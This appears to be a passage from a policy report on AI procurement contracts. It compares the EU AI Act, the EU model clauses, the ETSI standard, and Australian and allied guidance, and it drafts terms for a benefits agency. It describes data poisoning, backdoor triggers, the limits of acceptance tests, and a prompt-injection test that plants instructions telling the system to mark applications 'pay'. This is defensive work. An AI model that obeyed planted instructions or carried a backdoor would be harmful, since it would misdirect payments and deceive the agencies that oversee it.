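The US federal clause mainly protects the government's data. The European Union's AI Act requires some systems to resist particular attacks, including data poisoning, regardless of who buys them. Britain and Australia rely on voluntary standards, guidance and model contract terms, which buyers in other countries can reuse.

### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

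The Act's main security rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help public authorities decide who receives benefits. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, Article 15(5) requires these systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The provider, usually the developer, must choose technical measures that suit the risks and circumstances. Where appropriate, these must deal with:

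- data poisoning
- model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples, the altered inputs described earlier
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

This covers the hospital's worry about planted phrases, but it is a very incomplete threat statement. The Act doesn't specify how many records the attacker can alter or how often an attack may succeed. Ius Laboris, an alliance of law firms, points out that the Act also does little to explain the attacks or what would be "appropriate".

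Theft of weights fits the Act's wording poorly, because copying a model doesn't alter the original's outputs. It would have to count as a confidentiality attack, a term the Act doesn't define. Recital 76, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model. It also calls on providers to take account of the underlying computers (artificialintelligenceact.eu), where a thief would find the weights. The wording may not cover the dishonest records clerk either, since a supplier could argue that an employee whose job is to assign labels is neither unauthorised nor a third party.

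Article 15(5) doesn't apply yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. One reason for the delay was to let companies have the necessary standards before the rules apply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. A benefits agency that signs a five-year contract now will probably still be using the system in December 2027, so the contract should state who pays for any changes the Act requires.

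The draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to support Article 15(5). Its scope, in CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, repeats the Act's list of attacks almost word for word. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Until then, a buyer can cite the draft but should give its date, because the text may change. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published non-binding interim advice in its *Conformity assessment guideline*.

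### The EU model contractual clauses

A public buyer that doesn't want to wait can put similar duties in its contract. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is the full version of a set of terms first published in 2023. A light version covers other systems. Buyers attach either version to a main contract, which must cover payment, acceptance and liability. The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission describes them as a working document that doesn't reflect its official position.

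Article 8 of the clauses requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness, safety and cybersecurity. Before delivery, the supplier must at least carry out the measures described in Annex H. But Annex H mostly leaves the buyer to write those measures, then repeats the Act's list of attacks. It is also slightly weaker than the Act, because it states only that the measures "may include" defences against those attacks.

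Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls Article 8 "an empty shell". On this view, the few buyers with enough expertise to fill in the annexes would hardly need the clauses, while the rest will accept whatever the supplier proposes. That criticism is largely right, although no standard form could set one threshold for both a benefits system and a spelling checker. Sanchez-Graells suggests a library of worked-out options for each annex, which would help more than another revision of the clauses.

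The hospital could put its 200-record test in Annex H. Article 2 requires the supplier to test the system before delivery against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, and in the buyer's environment if asked. If the hospital leaves the thresholds blank, the supplier will probably choose them. Article 2 also lets the supplier judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and "delivery" happens when the supplier announces that the system meets the agreed conditions. The main contract therefore needs an acceptance test that the hospital controls.

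The clauses require the supplier to hand over, on request, the latest version of all datasets used to develop the system, including the supplier's own and other companies' data, unless Annex B provides otherwise. A contractor that fine-tunes an open-weight model and signs without completing Annex B could be promising to hand over base-model training data it has never had.

#### Proof under the full and light versions

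Under the full version, the supplier assesses its own compliance before delivery and again after any "substantial modification". The buyer can audit once a calendar year and after each such modification. The supplier must answer questions, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. The buyer pays the auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, but owes no fee if the audit finds a breach. If the supplier doesn't fix the defects within the reasonable period set in the audit report, it is automatically in default.

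The definition of a substantial modification leaves a gap for hosted models. It excludes changes the supplier foresaw or planned in its first assessment, so a vendor that listed monthly weight updates in that assessment might avoid both a new assessment and an extra audit. A buyer can close the gap by treating every change to the weights as substantial.

The light version, also available in Dutch as the European Commission's *Modelcontractbepalingen voor overheidsopdrachten op het gebied van AI zonder hoog risico* (2025), has nearly the same Article 8 and Annex H as the full version. On request, the supplier must provide all the information needed to show that it complies. But the buyer has no right to audit, and the supplier doesn't have to carry out a formal assessment. A buyer who uses the light version for a system that handles sensitive records should copy the audit article from the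 full one.

### The British code and the ETSI standard

Britain began with a voluntary code from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* reports that 80% of respondents to a 2024 consultation supported the plan. The government then took the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which published a technical specification in April 2025 and a full European standard in December. The current version of the standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is EN 304 223 V2.1.1. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard.

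DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (July 2026) described the code as still voluntary and due for an update to match the ETSI standard. It is unclear whether DSIT has made that update. The two texts may differ, so a buyer should cite the standard by number and version.

The standard has 13 principles, from design to disposal, and assigns duties by role. A developer creates or adapts a model. A system operator installs or maintains it, for itself or as a service to someone else. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

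| Concern | Developer | System operator |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned public data | Shall document where the data came from and how the model uses it; should record each page's address and the time of collection | Should check logs for signs of poisoning |
| Tampered model files | Shall publish hashes for components it shares | Shall repeat evaluations of any released model it intends to use |
| Theft or copying | Shall protect confidential weights in proportion to the risk and limit attacks through its API | Shall identify suitable access controls for models and APIs |
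| New versions | Should test a major update as if it were a new model | Shall tell users before an update |
| A threat the developer can't resolve | Shall tell the operator | Shall tell users |

The records of addresses and collection times are useful because developers usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. If researchers later identify a poisoned website, a developer with good records can check whether and when it collected data from that site. For the hospital's open-weight base model, only the original developer could have kept these records. The standard accepts that some developer duties are less applicable to open-source models, but it requires an operator that uses a poorly documented model to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add safeguards.

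Another provision requires developers and operators to make systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks". That is as vague as "shall withstand data poisoning". The standard is more useful for the work around the hospital's own test. The hospital might write:

> The contractor shall meet the requirements for Developers in ETSI EN 304 223 V2.1.1 (2025-12). It shall also treat provisions 5.2.5-2.1 (independent security testers) and 5.4.1-2 (new tests after major updates) as mandatory.

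Without the second sentence, the contractor could test its own work, skip new tests after an update, and still comply. The contract should also specify who acts as operator. A contractor that fine-tunes and installs the model fits both definitions, and the hospital also becomes an operator if it takes over maintenance.

#### Certification

ETSI has a companion specification, TS 104 216, for evaluating systems against the standard. A contract can require the supplier to use it, but that doesn't amount to a certificate. The British government is creating a certification scheme for its separate code on software security, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI and cybersecurity under the spotlight*, but no government scheme for the AI code appears to exist. A buyer offered a certificate for EN 304 223 should ask who did the assessment and which version of the model it covered. ETSI (2026) addressed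 later updates in another specification, TS 104 008, which describes continuous, automated assessment in place of occasional audits.

Suppliers also can't assume that following EN 304 223 will satisfy the AI Act. EVS's Estonian catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation linked to the standard. A European buyer may eventually need evidence under both EN 304 223 and the finished version of prEN 18282.

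### Allied guidance on the supply chain

The Australian Signals Directorate published its AI supply-chain guidance on 16 October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026. Agencies in Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States co-signed the guidance, which this report cited earlier in its New Zealand edition.

For each risk, the guidance gives a question a buyer can ask a vendor, such as how the vendor ensures that nobody has maliciously tampered with its training data. It also links most of the attacks to NIST's catalogue. Data poisoning, for example, corresponds to five identifiers, including NISTAML.024. A buyer can copy these identifiers into a solicitation so that bidders from different countries address the same attacks. Theft of weights and copying a model through queries have no entries of their own, so the buyer has to add them.

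The agencies state that attackers are already poisoning AI training data, and cite research that found several organisations had been victims. The agencies don't name these organisations, so the statement adds only a little to the limited public record of such attacks.

They suggest several subjects for contract terms:

- **Data use.** The contract can restrict the vendor's use of the buyer's data for training and specify separate cloud locations for it.
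- **Audit.** The buyer can ask for the right to inspect the vendor's security. The guidance leaves the frequency, cost and scope to the parties, so the audit article in the EU clauses is a useful model.
- **Shared responsibility.** The parties list each security task and who performs it. For a hosted model, the vendor might repair its servers while the hospital controls staff accounts. Repeating the poisoning test after a model update is an easy task to forget, since each side may expect the other to do it.
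- **Continuity.** The contract can require the vendor to keep the service available or help the buyer recover from an interruption.

The guidance also recommends an AI bill of materials and wants suppliers to report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them.

### The Australian government's clauses

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published version 2.0 of its AI model clauses, which government buyers can use, on 17 March 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Australia’s Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement*. The agency's longer *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)* combines AI terms with ordinary technology contract terms. It has separate terms for a standard product and for one that the seller adapts or builds for the buyer. The template covers only cloud services, so a buyer installing an open-weight model on its own machines would have to change it.

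The template has terms on incident notice, supply-chain security, logging and the destruction of datasets. A "circuit breaker" term provides for intervening in the system or disengaging it. Sellers must permit audits, and buyers can add an audit of the seller's records about the AI system. Under another term, the buyer pays nothing if certain security incidents occur. That could give a seller a stronger incentive than the US clause's cap on decommissioning costs, depending on which incidents count.

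The headings refer to "Cyber Attacks" and "Harmful code" in general, with no separate heading for data poisoning or model theft. The agency tells buyers to assess their own risks and add terms for any risks the template doesn't cover. Buyers can also use a separate set of cyber risk clauses, which AGS, the government's legal service, describes as covering digital security, data protection and insurance.

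An audit right helps only if the seller has records to inspect. One clause bars sellers from using banned AI systems, which requires them to monitor their own supply chains. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* warns that suppliers may not currently do this in an auditable way. A buyer could specify the records the seller must keep, such as a dated list of every model used in the service.

### The terms compared

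| | Names attacks? | Sets a level of protection? | Who must show compliance? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Yes | No, only "appropriate" measures | Provider | By law, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU clauses, full version | Yes | Only if the buyer fills in the annexes | Supplier; the buyer may audit | Once in a contract |
| EU clauses, light version | Yes | Only if the buyer fills in the annexes | Supplier, on request | Once in a contract |
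| British code and ETSI standard | Yes | No, but it requires specific security work | Developers and operators, through their own records | Once in a contract |
| Allied guidance | Yes, mostly with NIST identifiers | No | Whoever the contract names | No |
| Australian template | In general terms | Depends on the terms the buyer selects | Seller, who must permit audits | Once in a contract |

A buyer can combine these documents but has to supply its own threshold. The allied guidance has the best labels for attacks, the ETSI standard has the clearest list of routine duties, and the full EU clauses have the most detailed audit terms.

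### Whether purchasing rules spread to private markets

Supporters of public purchasing rules often argue that these rules also raise standards for private customers. A vendor that changes its product to win government work may sell the same product to everyone. Private buyers can also copy public terms instead of paying lawyers to write new ones.

Oregon State Bar's *A resource map* describes the EU clauses as rapidly becoming a source of best practice for private contracts. It mostly cites law firms saying that private customers could use the clauses, which doesn't show how many do. *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement* (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) makes the plausible prediction that other customers will follow the Australian clauses at least in part.

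DSIT's survey is somewhat better evidence because companies reported what they do. Of the 50 AI security providers in it, 92% knew of the British code, and half referred to the code or the standard when creating or selling services. Just under half of all providers surveyed, including those that sell software security, said contractual obligations made clients interested. More cited regulation, and a large majority cited clients' own wish for protection. But these companies sell security services and took part voluntarily, so their answers are weak evidence of whether AI developers have changed their products.

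Influence also runs from companies to governments. The ETSI standard cites security frameworks from Google, Cisco and Amazon, and documents from OpenAI and Nvidia. If one of those companies meets the standard, it may already have been doing much of what it requires. Suppliers can have the same kind of influence over a single contract when public buyers accept their proposals, which is what worries Sanchez-Graells.

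Some requirements should spread more easily than others. Publishing a hash or using a safe file format costs a vendor about the same for one customer as for a thousand, so every customer is likely to benefit. But a vendor with 1,000 customers, each entitled to one audit a year, could face four audits every working day. It will probably offer most customers a shared report and keep individual inspections for its largest buyers.

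From December 2027, the AI Act will apply directly to high-risk systems sold to private customers as well as public ones. That should change private products more than voluntary clauses do, and it will make the effect of purchasing rules harder to measure. For now, a private buyer that wants a term used in government contracts should ask for it in its own contract.

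## Writing requirements that can be tested and enforced

Even with a sensible threshold, a buyer can't use a requirement if it can't check whether the supplier met it. Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier example wants to keep its fine-tuned model private. The clause "The contractor shall protect the weights" doesn't specify what to check or what happens if the contractor fails.

The agency can start with a specific duty for the contractor, such as letting only approved staff open the files. The contractor's access log provides the evidence. As an acceptance test, the agency tries to open the files from an unapproved account before paying. Once the system is running, the contractor must report any unapproved access and any change in where it stores the files. An auditor can compare the log with the server's own records. If a cloud company holds a backup, the contractor must include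 the same rule in its contract with that company. The agency's contract also needs to state the remedy, meaning what the contractor must repair or pay if somebody breaks the rule.

When Lugo and Davis took their invented targeting system through the Pentagon's planning process, they found explicit official guidance on testing AI but only partial guidance on data, traceability, upkeep and human oversight. For example, a programme office could write its own rules for when falling accuracy should lead to retraining or a return to an older version, but it would have to know to ask for them. Otherwise it would probably rely on whatever the contractor proposed.

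### Promises of result and promises of process

No vendor can know that a model contains no backdoor, since every detection method described earlier can miss one. A contract can instead ask for a promise about process rather than result, such as that the vendor ran specific checks on specific files and kept the records. A vendor can make that promise truthfully because it knows whether it ran the checks.

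Vendors can also truthfully promise some results. A buyer can check that a file is in a weights-only format, that its hash matches the publisher's, or that the model passed a particular test. Results that cover every possible input or attacker are harder to promise truthfully.

A vendor can fully keep a promise to follow a process and still deliver a poisoned model. Its claim to have followed the process can also be untrue. LOGZONE, a contractor to the US Navy, gave itself a perfect score of 110 for following the NIST SP 800-171 security standard, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). A government audit in 2024 gave it a negative score. A buyer therefore needs records of what the vendor did, and someone other than the vendor to check them.

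A vendor can also agree to pay if a backdoor turns up, without claiming there isn't one. This works like insurance. If the chance of a harmful backdoor were 1% and the loss $2 million, the promise would cost the vendor $20,000 on average. But nobody knows the chance, so most vendors will either refuse or cap the payment at a low amount. The buyer would also have to prove that a backdoor caused the loss, which is hard when an ordinary mistake looks much the same.

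### What an acceptance test can establish

Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts to manipulate a system and they all fail. If the true success rate were p, the chance of that happening would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If 300 attack attempts all fail, the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, all 300 attempts would fail less than one time in 20. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, again with no successes.

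A rule that allows no successes can be harsh on a good supplier. The table compares it with a test of 1,000 attempts that allows up to four successes, which also gives an upper limit of just under 1%.

| True success rate of the attacks | Chance of passing with 0 successes in 300 | Chance of passing with up to 4 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | More than 99% |
| 0.25% | 47% | 89% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 44% |
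| 1% | 5% | 3% |

A system four times better than the 1% limit would fail the shorter test more than half the time. The supplier would have to raise its price to cover that risk, so the longer test may be cheaper for the buyer overall.

The contract should also limit the number of retests, because a system with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the shorter test in one try but a 14% chance of passing at least once in three. Each retest should use new attacks so that the contractor can't pass by defending only against the attacks it has already seen, without fixing the general weakness.

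These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If a tester runs 30 injected instructions ten times each, and the model always responds to the same instruction in the same way, the 300 attempts provide only as much information as 30. The upper limit is then about 9.5%. A tester should use many different attacks, written by more than one person.

The limit also applies only to attacks of the kind tested. It gives almost no information about a backdoor whose trigger was not among the attempts. If the trigger is three words in a set order from a list of 1,000, with repeats allowed, there are a billion possible phrases, and 300 guesses would cover 0.00003% of them. A backdoor that also responded to phrases close to its trigger would be easier to find, but not enough to make guessing a useful search.

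Experiments by Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence that stops nearly all fixed attacks can fail against most attacks that adapt to it. A buyer can give a tester time to study the system and try to beat it, but the tester's success depends on their skill and the time allowed, so the contract cannot set a simple percentage.

### Terms for a benefits agency

Suppose a contractor charges the agency $400,000 to fine-tune an open-weight language model on 50,000 past applications and install it on the agency's servers. The contractor maintains the system for three years and, as before, an officer makes the final decision. The terms below are short illustrations with invented figures, and a lawyer would have to fit them to the main contract.

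**Data origin**

> The Contractor shall fine-tune the model only on records that the Agency supplies or approves in writing. For every training run, it shall log each file's hash, each change to a record and the name of the person who made the change. It shall deliver the log with the model. If the log is incomplete or does not match the Agency's records, the Agency may reject the model, and the Contractor shall repeat the run at its own expense.

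The agency can check the hashes against its own copies in a few minutes. It should pair this term with a poisoning test like the hospital's, because the records can be poisoned even if the log is accurate.

The contractor can't make the same promise about the base model, but it can state where it downloaded the model, give the file's hash and report what the developer has disclosed about the training data, even if that is nothing.

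**Component disclosure**

> The Contractor shall deliver an AI bill of materials with each version. It shall list the base model, datasets, software packages, wrapper, settings files and outside services, with the version and source of each and the hash of each file. The Agency may compare the list with the installed system and may withhold 5% of the price until the two match. The Contractor shall correct any later error within five working days or forfeit that month's maintenance fee.

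Foley & Lardner's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, a law firm's advice to manufacturers, gives the example of a factory whose inspection tool begins missing defects after a vendor's update. Without an AI-BOM, which lists the tool's components, the factory can't tell why. The firm recommends specifying the minimum contents of an AI-BOM, since its format is less settled than that of bills of materials for ordinary software. It also wants vendors to confirm that the list is materially accurate and complete.

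US defence contractors have another reason to keep such a list. Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defence act bars them from using certain foreign AI on defence contracts, according to the National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026). The ban extends to AI from companies under Chinese, Russian, North Korean or Iranian influence, so a contractor must trace who owns each model and service it uses.

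**Protection of the fine-tuned weights**

> The Agency owns the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. The Contractor shall keep the fine-tuned weights only on machines that the Agency has approved, encrypt every stored copy, and give access only to people on an agreed list. It shall send the Agency the access log every month and report any unapproved copy or access within 24 hours of discovering it. If the Contractor breaks this term, it shall pay the Agency's reasonable costs of investigating and of notifying applicants, up to $2 million.

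The sentence on ownership prevents a dispute that existing rules don't settle. The National Law Review article warns that the US government may claim fine-tuned weights because it paid for the fine-tuning, even if the base model is entirely commercial. A contractor that uses one base model for many customers would want to keep that claim as narrow as possible. Under this sentence, the agency owns only the changes, and the base model's licence still governs the rest.

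**Injection testing**

> A tester whom the Agency chooses shall take 1,000 applications that the system marks "investigate" and add a different instruction to each, telling the system to mark it "pay". The Contractor shall not see the instructions beforehand. The system passes if it then marks no more than four of the applications "pay". The tester shall then spend ten working days devising new attacks and report the results to both parties. The Agency shall pay 30% of the price once the system has passed and the Contractor has delivered a fix or workaround for each attack in the report. After a second failure, the Agency may end the contract and recover what it has paid.

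The fixed test gives the contractor a clear standard to price. The ten days of adaptive attacks have no pass mark, because a determined tester will probably find an attack that works. A workaround might be to send any application containing hidden text to an officer without scoring it.

**Updates**

> The Contractor shall not change the weights, wrapper or settings until the Agency has had 20 working days to test the new version and has approved it in writing. The Contractor shall supply an updated bill of materials and its own test results with each proposed change. It may install an urgent security repair at once if it tells the Agency the same day. If a new version fails a test that the old one passed, the Contractor shall restore the old version within one working day. It shall forfeit the maintenance fee for any month in which it makes an unapproved change.

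This gives the agency more warning than the federal clause, whose seven-day notice period starts only when the contractor identifies a harmful change. Lugo and Davis warn that a programme office may treat a significant change to a model as an ordinary software update and skip the necessary checks. Requiring approval for every change to the weights avoids arguments about which changes are significant.

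The agency also needs a trigger for retesting when the applications change but the system does not. It could require a new accuracy test if the share of the model's marks that officers overturn in a month is 3 percentage points higher than it was during acceptance. The right threshold depends on how much that share normally varies.

**Exit**

> Within 30 days of the contract's end, the Contractor shall hand over the fine-tuned weights, the labelled training records, and the logs and code needed to repeat the training. It shall then delete every copy it holds of the Agency's records, queries and fine-tuned weights, and provide a signed list of each location, the date of deletion and the person responsible. The Agency may inspect those locations and shall withhold 10% of the price until it has received the list and completed any inspection.

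The agency should repeat a training run with these materials before releasing the final payment. Lugo and Davis found that a programme could secure enough rights to deploy a model but still lack the labels and documentation to retrain it.

#### Audit and flow-down

One audit clause can cover all six terms. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls for independent assessments at least once a year and after significant changes, by people outside the teams that build or run the system. The guidelines list evidence to keep, such as training datasets, usage logs, security settings and test results, with a way to trace each deployed system to its model version and training data. The agency could copy that list into the contract. It should also adopt the recommendation for a repair plan with deadlines and a follow-up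 test, because faults may remain if the audit ends with a report.

The contractor would have to impose the relevant terms on any company that holds the agency's records or weights. The base model's developer is outside the contract, so for that model the agency has to rely on the contractor's checks of the downloaded files and on its own tests.

### When a security statement is untrue

A supplier to the US government that lies about security can face liability under the False Claims Act as well as a contract claim. The Act, in the U.S. Code (2010), covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or makes a false statement material to one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. A statement is material if it could naturally influence payment. The Act can also cover claims made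 to a body that spends federal grants, which may include a state benefits agency.

The penalty is three times the government's loss plus a fine. If the contractor falsely stated that it had scanned the model, and a court put the agency's loss at the full $400,000, the contractor would owe $1.2 million plus the fine. The court could reduce the $1.2 million to as little as double the loss if the contractor cooperated fully and reported everything it knew within 30 days of learning about the violation, before any legal action began and without knowing of an investigation.

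Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. Recent cybersecurity cases have ended in these settlements:

| Company | Main allegation | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | Missing security plans, and sensitive data in an outside company's cloud without proper safeguards | $13 million |
| Illumina | Gene-sequencing systems with security flaws, and false statements that their software met ISO and NIST standards | $9.8 million |
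| A defence contractor and the company that bought its cybersecurity business | Failure to follow required security rules | $8.4 million |
| Honeywell Aerospace | One network that did not meet NIST SP 800-171 | $2.04 million |
| LOGZONE | A perfect self-assessment that an audit contradicted | $507,144 |

Illumina's case is the closest to an AI vendor's because the allegations concerned the security of the products it sold. The Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* states that the claims were allegations only, with no finding of liability. Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, reported that ILC also settled without admitting liability. None of the five cases was about poisoned data or a stolen model, so it remains uncertain how courts would apply the Act to those.

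A share of the settlement gives employees a strong reason to come forward. ILC's former cybersecurity director will receive $2.35 million, a former Illumina director was due $1.9 million, and the former employee in the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026) was due $375,823. Each share was between 18% and 20% of the settlement. Employees may know that a report is false when the buyer cannot tell. A contract that requires detailed records makes whistleblowing more likely to work, because an employee can point to a scan that never took place more easily than to a general failure to be "secure".

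Selling the company doesn't necessarily end the liability. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes how the buyer in the $8.4 million case became responsible for the earlier contractor's conduct. An agency whose AI supplier is about to be sold could cite this case to persuade the prospective buyer to check the supplier's security statements before the sale.

The National Law Review article lists statements about AI that could lead to a False Claims Act case, including exaggerated claims of accuracy, claims of testing that never happened and wrong information about where training data came from. It adds that a contractor might be liable for poisoned data if the contamination was "knowable and undisclosed". That may go too far, because the Act requires at least reckless disregard, and a contractor can carefully run every agreed check and still miss the poisoned data. A contractor that declares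 a model free of backdoors without checking faces a much greater risk of liability.

In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that if the government pays in full while knowing that a supplier broke a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. An agency that pays in full despite knowing that a training log is incomplete may therefore weaken a later case under the False Claims Act. Enforcement under the Act is also slow. The conduct alleged against Illumina began in 2016, and the settlement came in 2025. The agency needs contract remedies to get a faulty system repaired while the system is still in use.

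### Practical objections

Vendors will object that disclosing their training data or components would give away trade secrets. That is sometimes true, and a published list of components could also help an attacker. Foley & Lardner suggest three alternatives: placing the information in escrow with a neutral party, having an outside expert review it, or showing more sensitive details to fewer people under stricter confidentiality. An agency worried about a suspicious phrase could ask the expert to search the vendor's data for it and report only whether it appears. If the vendor refuses all three, the agency can still buy the system, but it should treat the base model as unchecked and limit what the system can do.

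**Small suppliers may be unable to bear the cost.** Under the terms above, the agency holds back $180,000, or 45% of the price, and keeps $40,000 of that until the contract ends. A company with ten employees might struggle to pay its staff. The agency could accept a bank guarantee for part of the sum, or pay more once the system passes its tests. Testing also has a fixed cost. If the injection test took $20,000 of staff time, that would be 5% of this contract but half of a $40,000 one. Several agencies could share a tester and a set of test attacks, provided the tester keeps adding new ones. Some small suppliers will still drop out, which reduces competition, so an agency should leave out any term that doesn't address a harm it expects.

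Large vendors often set the terms for hosted models, and a single agency has little power to change them. Contractors also end up setting the terms when an office doesn't know what to ask for, as Lugo and Davis observed. An agency can do better by asking for a few things that require little of the vendor, such as a fixed model version or notice of a change, than by sending a long list that the vendor will reject. Agencies that buy together have more influence, as GSA's federal clause shows. A buyer can also get some protection without the vendor's agreement by running its own tests and controlling what the system can read and do.

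**Buyers may have nobody who can run the tests.** *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) recommends bringing in outside experts and judging products against requirements set in advance. The guide draws on more than 1,200 sources, which an agency without testers probably lacks the staff to read. The agency should hire its expert before it invites bids, so that the expert can point out requirements that can't be tested. The expert should not also work for the contractor. The Pentagon has detailed guidance on AI testing, but much of it is in supplementary documents. Lugo and Davis warn that an office that misses these documents may test a model as if it always gave the same output.

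**Liability caps may be far below the harm.** Suppose the contractor's liability for wrong decisions is limited to the $400,000 price, and the fraud ring described earlier finds a phrase that makes the model answer "pay". With officers checking every claim, the agency loses $22,500 a month, and its losses reach the cap in almost 18 months. If the model approves payments by itself, the agency loses $450,000 a month, and its losses pass the cap in 27 days.

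The agency could negotiate a higher cap for security failures, like the one in the term on weights, and require the contractor to carry insurance. But a small contractor can't pay $5 million even if the contract requires it, and an insurer may exclude losses it can't estimate. Keeping the officers would save the agency $427,500 a month in this example, before subtracting their wages, and no one would have to prove in court what went wrong.
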